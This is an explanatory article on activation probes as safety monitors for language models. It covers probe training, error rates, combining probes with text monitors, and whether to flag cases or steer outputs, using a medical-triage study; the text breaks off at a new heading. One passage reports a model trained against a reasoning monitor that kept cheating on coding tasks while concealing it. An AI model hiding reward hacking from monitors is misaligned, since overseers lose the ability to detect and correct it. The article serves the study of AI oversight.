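# Activation probes as independent safety monitors for language models

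## Using a probe to flag a case or to change the output

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The probe predicts some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a statement is true. Most probes are little more than a weighted sum, so running them alongside the model takes very little compute.

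A developer can use a probe's prediction in two ways. One is to flag the case for further checking and leave the model's output unchanged. The other is to alter the activations while the model is still writing, so that it produces a different answer. Experiments are needed to show which use works better and under what conditions, and the answer depends on whoever receives the flag as much as on the probe.

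### A missed emergency

Suppose a parent messages a health programme to say that a toddler has swallowed some of a grandparent's heart tablets and now seems sleepy. The language model that screens the messages is instructed to name the action needed if a message contains a hazard, and otherwise to reassure the sender. It reassures the parent, even though its activations while producing the reply resemble those for other emergencies and are quite unlike those for routine messages.

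Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. A physician wrote half of them to cover 18 kinds of hazard, including anaphylaxis, paediatric overdose and dangerous drug combinations. The other half were real messages, with identifying details removed, from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged 144 of the 400 to be hazards. The model's replies urged prompt action in 65 of those cases and did not in the other 79. A probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless messages almost perfectly.

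Much stronger models show something similar in their written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that when frontier models were tested on cancer care, the correct next step appeared in the reasoning but not in the final decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. Anyone reading the text could spot those cases, so a probe is of most interest where the text gives no such sign.

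### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which reworks each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that the list *h* after layer ℓ is

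*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that layers use to pass information to one another. Whatever an early layer adds stays available unless a later layer removes it, so a probe at one depth can detect something the model computed in a much earlier layer.

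Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, and its residual stream holds 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so a message of 100 tokens produces about ten million activations. To get a single list of 3,584 numbers for the whole message, a researcher picks one layer and then either averages over the tokens, as Basu and colleagues did for their probe, or uses the list at the last token.

### How to train a linear probe

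Training a probe starts with labelled examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, using high-stakes and low-stakes examples written by GPT-4o. One high-stakes example is an angry complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site, and one low-stakes example is a remark about putting heritage recipes into a documentary. The researchers run each example through the language model and store the activations from one layer (layer 31 of 80 in their main experiments with Llama-3.3-70B).

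Call the stored list *x*. A linear probe has one weight for each number in *x*, which together make up a weight vector *w*, and a constant *b*. Its score is

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The product *w* · *x* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −3 gives 0.05. Fitting the probe means adjusting *w* and *b* until labelled hazards score close to 1 and harmless examples close to 0. The language model does not change. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged.

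A probe with 3,584 weights, trained on only 400 messages, can match its training labels by chance. Researchers guard against this by penalising large weights and by scoring the probe on examples it did not see in training. *Agent Safety From Within*, a 2026 study of harmful behaviour in AI agents, used validation data to choose the layer and the size of the penalty, then scored the test set once. Unlike a text classifier, which can move from model to model, the finished probe fits one version of one model, because it depends on how that version arranges its activations (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026).

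### Measuring the errors

A detector's performance measures come from four counts. The counts below treat Qwen's own replies in the triage experiment as the detector.

| | Hazard | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reply urged prompt action | 65 | 40 |
| Reply did not | 79 | 216 |

Sensitivity is the share of hazards caught, 65 of 144, or 45%. The miss rate is the remaining 55%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that drew a warning anyway, 40 of 256, or 16%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that were correct, 65 of 105, or 62%. (Basu and colleagues counted a warning when the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911". A broader phrase list raised the sensitivity to 73%, so the exact figures depend on how one reads the replies.)

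Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common hazards are. Among the physician-written messages, two thirds of which were hazards, 62 of 84 warnings (74%) were correct. Among the real messages, 6% of which were hazards, only 3 of 21 warnings (14%) were correct, even though the false-alarm rate was lower. Twelve real hazards are too few to measure sensitivity well, but the overall rates in the table give a similar result. At those rates, in 1,000 messages with 60 hazards, the replies would catch about 27 hazards and raise about 147 false alarms, so roughly one warning in six would be correct.

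The fifth measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, so random guessing gives 0.5. Basu and colleagues' best probe, at layer 23, reached 0.982. They compare that figure with the replies' 45% sensitivity and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUROC and sensitivity measure different things. A fairer comparison is the share of all 400 messages sorted correctly, which still shows a large gap, with 96% for the probe and 70% for the replies.

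A second reason for caution is that the hazards and the harmless messages came largely from different sources. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while real patients wrote 188 of the 256 harmless messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of a message would score an AUROC of about 0.83 on this collection. The probe did much better, but some of its success may rest on the difference in style. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length the general problem that a probe can detect something that is merely correlated with the property of interest. Even a probe that detects the right property shows only that the information is present in the activations, and later layers may never use it.

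### Sending the case onward

In the flagging design, the model runs as it would without a probe. Software copies the activations at the chosen layer, computes the score and compares it with the threshold. The system sends the reply if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, it might withhold the reply, or pass the case to a nurse, who reads the message and the reply, or to a second classifier that uses more compute. The probe can score the patient's message before the model starts writing, and can keep scoring as the reply grows. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) presents scoring during generation as a probe's main advantage over checks that need a finished response.

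How accurate a probe must be depends on what happens after it flags a case. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. They considered that too weak for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users. But if a flag only triggers another check, a false alarm uses some computing time and the user never notices, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch far more cases. McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade like this, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model rechecks those with the least certain scores.

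### Changing the answer

Repair means turning a wrong or unsafe output into a right one, and steering is the form of repair that works on activations. It needs a direction to push in. The usual recipe is to collect activations from cases where the model did what the developer wants and from cases where it did not, average each set, and subtract:

*v* = mean activations (wanted) − mean activations (unwanted).

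While the model generates its reply, software adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. Later layers process the altered residual stream, which can change the output. For the triage task, Basu and colleagues computed *v* by subtracting the average activation for hazards the model had missed from the average for hazards it had caught, and tried values of α from 0.5 to 10.

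In another medical example from Barez and colleagues, an assistant tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient insists it was only stress. To counter this, a developer writes pairs of statements, one maintaining an assessment under pressure and one abandoning it to please the user, and uses the average difference between their activations as *v*.

The weight vector of a trained probe can also serve as *v*, but the direction that best detects a problem may not be the best one for fixing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and the best directions for probing and steering differed in every model. For example, suppose hazardous and harmless messages differ by one unit, on average, in each of two activations, but the second activation has nine times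 the variance of the first within each group. A good probe gives the second activation a ninth of the weight it gives the first, while a push that makes a typical message of one kind resemble the other has to move both equally, so the two directions are about 39 degrees apart. In real models the angle varies with the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found it was near zero for the format of an answer and about 83 degrees for invented facts.

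If a probe flags a harmless message, a nurse loses a minute and the reply stays correct. Steering may turn a correct reply into a wrong one, and no one would have a reason to check it. But a flag helps only if the reviewer has time to look and judges better than the model did, whereas steering needs no reviewer and causes no wait.

Some designs combine flagging with changing the output. Sadeghi and Becker tried steering the model only on questions that a probe had flagged. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used probes to trigger a block or a new attempt at the answer in *When Do Model Internals Help?*.

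### From thermometer to monitor

Researchers first used probes to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks to test how easily it could identify the object in the picture from that layer. They compared the probes to thermometers and made sure that the measurements never influenced the model. In one network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layers they measured. Over the next few years, language researchers used the same method to find which layers held information about syntax or sentence length.

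Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and co-workers with first showing, in 2018, that a trained probe can steer a model. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to predict whether a statement was true, and Li and co-workers used probes to choose which parts of a model to push towards truthful answers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces both lines of work. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues called measuring activations "reading" and changing them "control". *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) reports that researchers use activation monitors to look for misuse, deception and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

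Basu and colleagues' best attempt at steering left most of the missed hazards uncorrected. In March 2026, they suggested using the probe as an "independent safety monitor" that prompts human review, instead of trying to make the model correct itself. They proposed this as future work and did not test it. They also left open what the probe should predict. A probe for hazards also flags emergencies that the model handled well, so a reviewer who wants only the errors has to check the model's reply in each flagged case. The probe's independence needs testing too, because it reads activations from the same model whose mistakes it should catch.

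Medicine has long used second checks and automated warnings like those a probe can provide. In breast screening, a second radiologist often reads the same images as the first. Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about the drugs they prescribe. Studies of these practices measure how many missed cases a second reader catches and how people's attention changes when most warnings are false.

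## What a second signal can add in theory

Suppose a company screens a million exchanges between users and its language model, and 100 of them are harmful. A text monitor misses 20% of the harmful exchanges, and a probe on the model's activations misses 30%. Each detector also flags 1% of the harmless exchanges. The text monitor alone therefore catches 80 harmful exchanges and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The benefit of adding the probe depends on which 30 harmful exchanges it misses and how the company combines the two sets of flags.

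### Flag if either detector fires

If the company acts on a flag from either detector, a harmful exchange goes undetected only when both miss it. If the first detector's miss rate is *m*₁ = 0.2, the probe's is *m*₂ = 0.3, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss is *m*₁*m*₂ = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Out of 100 harmful exchanges, an average of 6 then go undetected instead of 20, because the probe catches 14 that the first detector misses.

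Usually the misses do have something to do with each other. To measure how much, give each detector a 1 for every harmful exchange it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. The covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − *m*₁*m*₂, and each score has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the error correlation, φ. Rearranged, that is

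P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

In the example, the square root is 0.183. With φ = 0.5, the chance of a double miss is 0.06 + 0.092 = 0.152, so both monitors miss about 15 harmful exchanges and the probe adds only 5 catches. The probe still catches 70% of harmful exchanges overall, but the sensitivity that matters in a second detector is its catch rate on the 20 that the text monitor missed, which is just 24%.

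Because the two miss rates differ, φ cannot reach 1 here. Its maximum is 0.76, where the probe misses everything the text monitor misses and adds nothing, and its minimum is −0.33, where the two never miss the same exchange. A developer who knows the miss rates but not the correlation can conclude only that the pair will catch between 80 and 100 of the 100. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives limits of this kind for any number of tests, and nobody can tighten them without data on how the tests' errors overlap.

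The extra catches cost a lot of false alarms. The probe flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, and if the two detectors' false alarms are unrelated, only 100 or so of those already had a flag from the text monitor. Reviewers therefore get about 9,900 new false flags along with the 14 new catches. The positive predictive value of the added flags is 0.14%, or about 710 reviews per extra catch. With φ = 0.5 between the misses, it falls to 0.05%, or about 2,050 reviews per extra catch. If 1% of exchanges were harmful instead of 0.01%, the same two detectors with independent errors would need only 8 reviews per extra catch. (All these figures assume one check per exchange. A probe that scores every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm.)

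Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, work through a real case, a stool test for bowel cancer that doctors can repeat. One test catches about 90% of cancers. A second would raise that to 99% if the errors were independent, and to 94.5% if their correlation, φ, were 0.5. In the paper's data, the first test missed one cancer out of ten, and the second missed the same one while adding 48 false positives among 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are far too few to show how strongly the errors are correlated, and a company with a new probe has much the same problem. It can measure the false-alarm rate closely on ordinary traffic, but to estimate φ it needs harmful exchanges that the text monitor missed, which nobody has found.

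### Why two detectors miss the same cases

Two detectors may fail on the same inputs even if different people built them on different principles. Software engineers ran into this problem with separately written programs, which they had hoped would fail independently. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

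Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

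The variance is positive whenever some cases are harder than others, so even versions that share nothing will tend to fail on the same cases. For two detectors with different weak spots, the covariance of their miss rates across cases replaces the variance.

This effect is enough to produce φ = 0.5 in the screening example. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges are blatant and 20 are well disguised. The text monitor misses 4 of the blatant ones and 16 of the disguised ones, and the probe misses 12 and 18. Within each group the errors are independent, so the expected number of double misses is 4 × 12/80 = 0.6 among the blatant exchanges and 16 × 18/20 = 14.4 among the disguised ones. The total is 15, two and a half times the 6 expected if errors were independent across all 100.

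A weaker probe can therefore add more than a stronger one. A probe that missed half of all harmful exchanges, but whose misses were independent of the text monitor's, would catch 10 that the monitor missed, twice as many as the probe with a 30% miss rate and φ = 0.5. Correlated detectors can still be useful. When Knight and Leveson combined their versions in threes and took the majority result, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios did worse than some single versions.

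### Requiring agreement, or settling disagreements

A company with too many false alarms might flag an exchange only when both detectors fire. If their errors are independent, this rule catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the harmful exchanges, fewer than either detector catches alone, but it cuts false alarms from about 10,000 to 100. More than a third of the flags are then correct.

Correlation has the opposite effects when a flag requires both detectors to fire rather than either one. If the detectors tend to catch the same harmful exchanges, fewer are missed because only one detector fired. But if they also tend to raise the same false alarms, requiring both removes fewer of them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a small demonstration on a grammar task, combining a monitor built on a model's internal features with a hand-written rule about sentence structure. Requiring both to fire removed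 every false alarm, because the two never raised one on the same sentence. Flagging when either fired was no better than using the internal monitor alone.

Arbitration is a compromise in which the company accepts the detectors' verdict when they agree and asks a further judge when they differ. The figures in the table are for a judge who flags 90% of the disputed harmful exchanges and 1% of the disputed harmless ones. The right-hand columns use a correlation of 0.5 between the two detectors' misses and between their false alarms.

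| Rule | Caught, independent errors | False flags, independent errors | Caught, φ = 0.5 | False flags, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 80 | 10,000 | 80 | 10,000 |
| Either fires | 94 | 19,900 | 85 | 14,900 |
| Both fire | 56 | 100 | 65 | 5,050 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 90 | 300 | 83 | 5,150 |

Arbitration looks excellent in the independent case, but it requires the judge to examine about 19,800 disputed exchanges. The judge also cannot catch a harmful exchange that both detectors missed, or clear a harmless one that both flagged.

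The order of the checks also affects how much compute they use. Under the both-fire rule, the company can run the probe, which takes little compute, on every exchange and the text monitor only on those the probe flags. This cascade gives the same results as running both detectors on every exchange, but it runs the text monitor about 10,000 times instead of a million. However, the text monitor can't catch anything the probe misses. Under the either-fires rule, the company can skip the text monitor only for exchanges the probe has flagged, which saves about 1% of the runs. Fanshawe and colleagues also describe a rule that sends only indeterminate results to the second test, similar to the cascade that McKenzie and colleagues built for uncertain probe scores.

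### What "independent" can mean

Basu and colleagues proposed the probe as an "independent safety monitor", and "independent" could have meant several things. The formula for double misses uses only the statistical meaning, that the errors are uncorrelated.

People also call a signal independent if it reaches the overseer by a separate channel. A text monitor judges what the model has written, so a model that describes a dangerous action in reassuring words may get that action past the monitor. A probe computes its score from the activations, so it does not need the model to put the information into words. The two channels are not fully separate, because the activations also reflect the text written so far. Nor do separate channels guarantee uncorrelated errors. If the model misses a hazard in a patient's message, its reply will be wrong and its activations may contain nothing for a probe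 to find. Two text monitors with different training could have less correlated errors than a text monitor and a probe.

A third property is that the developer has kept the signal out of training. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) illustrates the value of this with a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, so out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

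Now suppose the developer trains each model to pass the test, and that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. MacDermott expects training to make that change, which leaves the chance of alignment near the original 10%. This expectation is a judgement about how training behaves, while the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

Readers of the post objected that the ideas may not succeed or fail independently, since perhaps nearly all of them work or nearly none do. MacDermott also concedes that if 1% of models are aligned, and they pass twice as often as the others, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) is more permissive. It points out that all alignment training already rewards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and recommends training on some proxies while reserving others for evaluation. Even on that view,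 the case for holding some back is strong. The same post describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning kept cheating at coding tasks but stopped making it obvious in the reasoning.

Steering raises a similar problem without any training. If a developer steers with the probe's own weight vector *w* at strength α, the weighted sum that determines the probe's score rises by α|*w*|² whether or not the reply improves, so the same probe at that layer cannot be used to tell whether the steering worked. That requires checking the reply or using another detector.

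### The information ceiling

Activations can seem to offer an overseer information that no reader of the text could have. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proves that in principle they do not. Let *O* be everything the model has received and written up to the moment of the check, and let *Y* be the property that the monitor tries to predict. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from *O*, so *A* = *f*(*O*). Once *O* is known, *A* is known too, and

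*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0,

which means that the activations hold no further information about *Y*. The proof takes one line. Any rule *h* that uses the activations is also a rule that uses the text, because *h*(*A*) = *h*(*f*(*O*)). So the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible probe.

The best possible text monitor could use any function of the text, including one that reproduces all the computations of the monitored model. Real monitors are small, have seen few examples, or have only a fraction of a second to decide. Activations can help them even though the text determines the activations, just as being given the prime factors of a large number helps someone who would otherwise have to find them. The model has already computed its activations, so a probe can use them with very little extra computation. In two of four test settings, Gao found that activations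 improved detection over the more limited text-based monitors used for comparison.

The ceiling also depends on the text monitor receiving all of *O*. If the company's monitor receives only the final reply, but the model also read a confidential system prompt and a web page with hidden instructions, the activations can contain information that the monitor lacks. The company could then get the same benefit by giving the monitor more of the text.

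This suggests comparing the probe in the screening example with a text monitor that has a lower threshold. The probe added 14 catches at best, along with 9,900 false flags. The company could have accepted the same number of extra false flags from the text monitor by lowering its threshold until it flagged 2% of harmless exchanges. The probe is worth adding only if it finds more harmful exchanges than that change would, or finds as many at lower cost. It would never find more than an ideal text monitor with the full input, and its advantage is likely to shrink as text monitors get stronger.

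### When to flag and when to repair

Suppose the text monitor is itself a language model, as in Basu and colleagues' triage test. The company can either leave the monitor's verdicts unchanged and send the probe's extra flags to reviewers, or steer the monitor to try to improve its verdicts.

Let *H* be the number of harmful exchanges (the prevalence times the total), *m* the monitor's miss rate, *s* the probe's sensitivity on those misses, and *r* the chance that a reviewer who sees a correct flag acts on it properly. Putting right one missed case is worth *B*. There are *F* extra flags, and each costs *c* to review. Then

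gain from flagging = *H* *m* *s* *r* *B* − *F* *c*.

With independent errors and *r* = 0.9, this comes to 100 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 12.6 corrected misses for about 9,900 reviews. Flagging is worthwhile if one correction is worth more than the cost of about 790 reviews. At φ = 0.5, where *s* is 0.24, that threshold rises to about 2,280 reviews. If a person reviews each flag for $2, the thresholds are about $1,570 and $4,550. If another language model reviews each flag for one cent, they are about $8 and $23, provided that it acts correctly as often as the person would. The formula assumes that reviewers dismiss the false flags. If they wrongly act on 1% of them, the company also bears the cost of 99 new false alarms.

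For repair, let *k* be the share of missed cases that steering corrects and *d* the share of correctly caught cases that it spoils. Steering also causes *A* new false alarms (minus any old ones it removes), at a cost of *C* each. Then

gain from repair = *H* [*m* *k* − (1 − *m*) *d*] *B* − *A* *C*.

Suppose steering corrects half of the 20 misses but turns 5% of the 80 catches into misses. It gains 10 catches and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. Suppose it also raises false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless exchanges that the monitor had passed, or about 990 exchanges. Repair is then worthwhile if a correction is worth more than 165 false alarms. But if steering turned 15% of the catches into misses, it would lose 12 and gain 10, and no value of *B* could justify it.

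More generally, steering reduces the number of missed harmful cases only if *k*/*d* is greater than (1 − *m*)/*m*. If a monitor misses 20% of harmful cases, steering has to correct misses at more than 4 times the rate at which it spoils catches. If the monitor misses 5%, the ratio has to exceed 19. For Basu and colleagues' triage model, which missed more hazards than it caught, the ratio had to exceed only 0.8. Steering is most likely to help when the model's output is often wrong, which is also when a developer has the most reason to replace the model.

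Which option is better in the example depends on the cost of a false alarm. If each false alarm from steering only triggers a review (*C* = *c*) and the probe's errors are independent, flagging is better when a correction is worth more than about 1,350 reviews. Repair is better between 165 and 1,350, and neither is worth doing below 165. With φ = 0.5, flagging corrects only 4.4 misses for 9,900 reviews, and repair is better at any value above 165. If a false alarm from steering instead blocks a legitimate user and costs ten times as much as a review, repair costs as much in total as flagging. If the probe's errors are independent, flagging then corrects more misses for the same cost, so it is better whenever either option is worthwhile.

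The company could also steer only where the probe fires and the monitor does not. If the probe's and monitor's errors are independent, that group contains 14 of the missed harmful exchanges and none that the monitor caught, so steering would correct 7 misses without undoing any catches. It would apply to only 9,900 harmless exchanges instead of 990,000. These are the harmless exchanges the probe scores as most similar to harmful ones, so steering may turn more than 0.1% of them into false alarms. But that share would have to reach 10% to cause as many false alarms as steering everything.

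All of this assumes that *k* and *d* are known, but they can't be determined from a probe's accuracy. Gao cites work on a critic whose interventions could lower an agent's success rate even though its AUROC was 0.94.

### Setting the threshold for the pair

A developer usually picks a probe's threshold by weighing the harmful cases it catches against the false alarms it raises. This assumes each catch is worth the same however many flags come with it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed why that assumption fails in settings like cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm prompts a human operator to check the evidence. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two noisy detectors with partly correlated errors. The best threshold for the alarm alone was not the best for the two together, and designers could gain a great deal by adjusting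 it to the operator's workload.

The screening example shows a simple version of the same effect. Suppose reviewers can handle 2,000 extra flags. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe sends them about 9,900, including 14 harmful exchanges. If the reviewers pick 2,000 at random, they will see about 3 of the 14. Raising the threshold until the probe flags only 0.2% of harmless exchanges cuts the extra flags to just under 2,000, so the reviewers can see them all. If this raises the probe's miss rate from 30% to 55%, those flags include 9 harmful exchanges. The pair then catches three times as many of these exchanges, even though the probe is much less sensitive. Reviewers who worked through the original flags from the highest score down would do equally well. A company with an inexpensive automatic reviewer should lower the threshold instead.

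People may also change how they judge a case when a machine has judged it first. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, allow for this in a model of a radiologist who reads breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious spots. The radiologist's miss rate is

P(miss) = P(miss | software right) P(software right) + P(miss | software wrong) P(software wrong).

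Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers, in which 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The software fails on 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, and the radiologist misses 18.9% of all cancers. Making the software ten times as reliable on easy cancers lowers that only to 18.7%, because the radiologist does nearly as well on those without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with flawless software, the radiologist would miss 16.6% by failing to act on correctly placed marks. They add that these predictions hold only for small changes, since a radiologist who comes to trust better software may look less carefully.

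## Experiments that try to correct outputs through activations

Basu and colleagues tested four ways of editing activations in two language models, using their patient messages, to find out whether steering corrects more errors than it causes. The best edit raised the share of hazards caught from 45% to about 56%. Several of the others did no better than a random change.

### Four ways to edit a triage model

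One method used Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 that a developer can overwrite. Without changes, Steerling caught 51 of the 144 hazards. For each message, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose strength differed most between caught and missed hazards, then set them to fixed values. Oddly, the best setting switched the hazard concepts off. Among the physician-written hazards, it corrected 17 misses but caused the model to miss 25 hazards it had previously caught. Switching off random concepts did slightly less harm overall. The chosen concepts may have had little influence, since their average strength was 0.053 for caught hazards and 0.051 for missed ones.

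The other three methods used Qwen 2.5 7B, which had caught 65 hazards and missed 79. For one of them, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many separate features. At layer 14 they found 3,695 features associated with hazards. While Qwen wrote its replies, they held the top 20 features at either the level typical of caught hazards or twice that level. Neither setting changed the verdict on any hazard.

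Another method began with the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into word probabilities using the model's own final step. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" ranked low at every layer, on average below 13,000th place in a vocabulary of 152,064 even at the last layer. This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked only at the position that determines the first word of the reply, and few replies would start with "911". The ranks of these words differed most between caught and missed hazards at layer 22. The researchers therefore steered at that layer by taking the average difference in activations between the two groups, scaling it to length 1, and adding multiples of it at the last token.

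The last method did the same at layer 23, where the hazard probe had been most accurate.

| Edit | Misses corrected | Catches spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
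| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

At strength 1, steering did no better than a random push. Even the few changes seen may come from a difference in how Qwen chose its words. It sampled them at random in the original run but always chose the most likely word in the steered runs, and this alone could change some answers in both directions.

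The result at strength 10 is more convincing. If an edit were equally likely to help or to hurt, a split as lopsided as 19 to 4 would occur about 3 times in 1,000. The researchers didn't test a random direction at that strength because they ran out of computing time, but at strength 5 the random direction did harm while the computed one had a net gain of 10. The net gain was still growing at the highest strength they tried, so a higher strength might have worked better.

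Steering may work less well than these results suggest. Basu and colleagues computed the steering vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They also report steering results only for hazards, so it is unknown how many of the 256 harmless messages would have started to draw warnings. A model that warns more often will catch more hazards even if it is no better at telling them from harmless messages.

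The best steering edit corrected 24% of the hazards the model had missed but made it miss 6% of those it had caught. At those rates, steering reduces the total number of missed hazards only if the model misses more than about 20% of them without it.

The study did not test sending the probe's flags to a reviewer, but its published figures allow a rough comparison with steering. The layer 23 probe classified 385 of the 400 messages correctly. Even if all 15 of its errors were among the 79 hazards Qwen missed, it would have flagged at least 64 of them, while steering corrected 19. A reviewer would still have had to act on those flags, and the probe might not do as well on messages that all came from one source.

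### How much the triage model knew

Basu and colleagues treat the 53-point gap between the probe's AUROC and the replies' sensitivity as knowledge that the model fails to use. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that such a comparison can mislead. In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It always answered "yes" and so was right exactly half the time. But the difference between its output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The information had reached the output, and only the cut-off between the two answers was wrong. Qwen's output probabilities might likewise rank messages well even though its replies warn too rarely. Basu and colleagues would have had to compare the probe with those probabilities to find out.

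The keyword search that scored the replies also exaggerated the number of misses. It counted "call your doctor" as a warning but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider", even though the prompt given to Qwen described a care coordinator passing on the message. With the broader phrase list, the model caught 105 hazards and missed 39. About half of the 79 supposed misses had urged action in other words, and some of the 19 corrections may have been changes of wording. Basu and colleagues reply that the search treated steered and unsteered replies alike, but that makes the comparison fair only if steering does not affect the phrasing. If the original rates held for the revised counts, steering would correct about 9 misses and turn about 6 catches into misses.

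There are also doubts about the probe, whose AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. Because the probe averaged activations over the whole message, its input at that layer was close to a summary of which words appeared. This suggests the hazards were easy to recognise from their vocabulary, or from the style of the physician who wrote most of them. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the probe's accuracy separately for the physician's messages and the real ones.

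Some apparent triage failures come from the way a test asks for the answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 60 cases. Each model answered once in its own words and once by choosing one of four letters, with identical clinical text. Google's Gemma 3 4B was right in 72% of cases in free text and 55% with letters. It got 14 cases right only in free text. In 13 of those, it had picked the letter for seeing a doctor within a few weeks instead of within 24 to 48 hours. Randomly reassigning the letters to the same four options raised its accuracy with letters to 70%. The larger Gemma 3 12B did better with letters (82%) than in free text (72%).

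Fraile Navarro and colleagues also trained probes to detect emergencies. Over the tokens of the case description, AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats. At the token just before the answer letter, where the model chose its answer, it fell to 0.87 and 0.84 in the two Gemma models and to 0.53, close to chance, in Qwen3-8B. Basu and colleagues' probe averaged over the whole message, but their steering changed only the last token, so the near-perfect probe score may reflect activations that the steering didn't change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' own edits were no more successful, changing at most 2 of 60 answers.

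### Errors that each need a different correction

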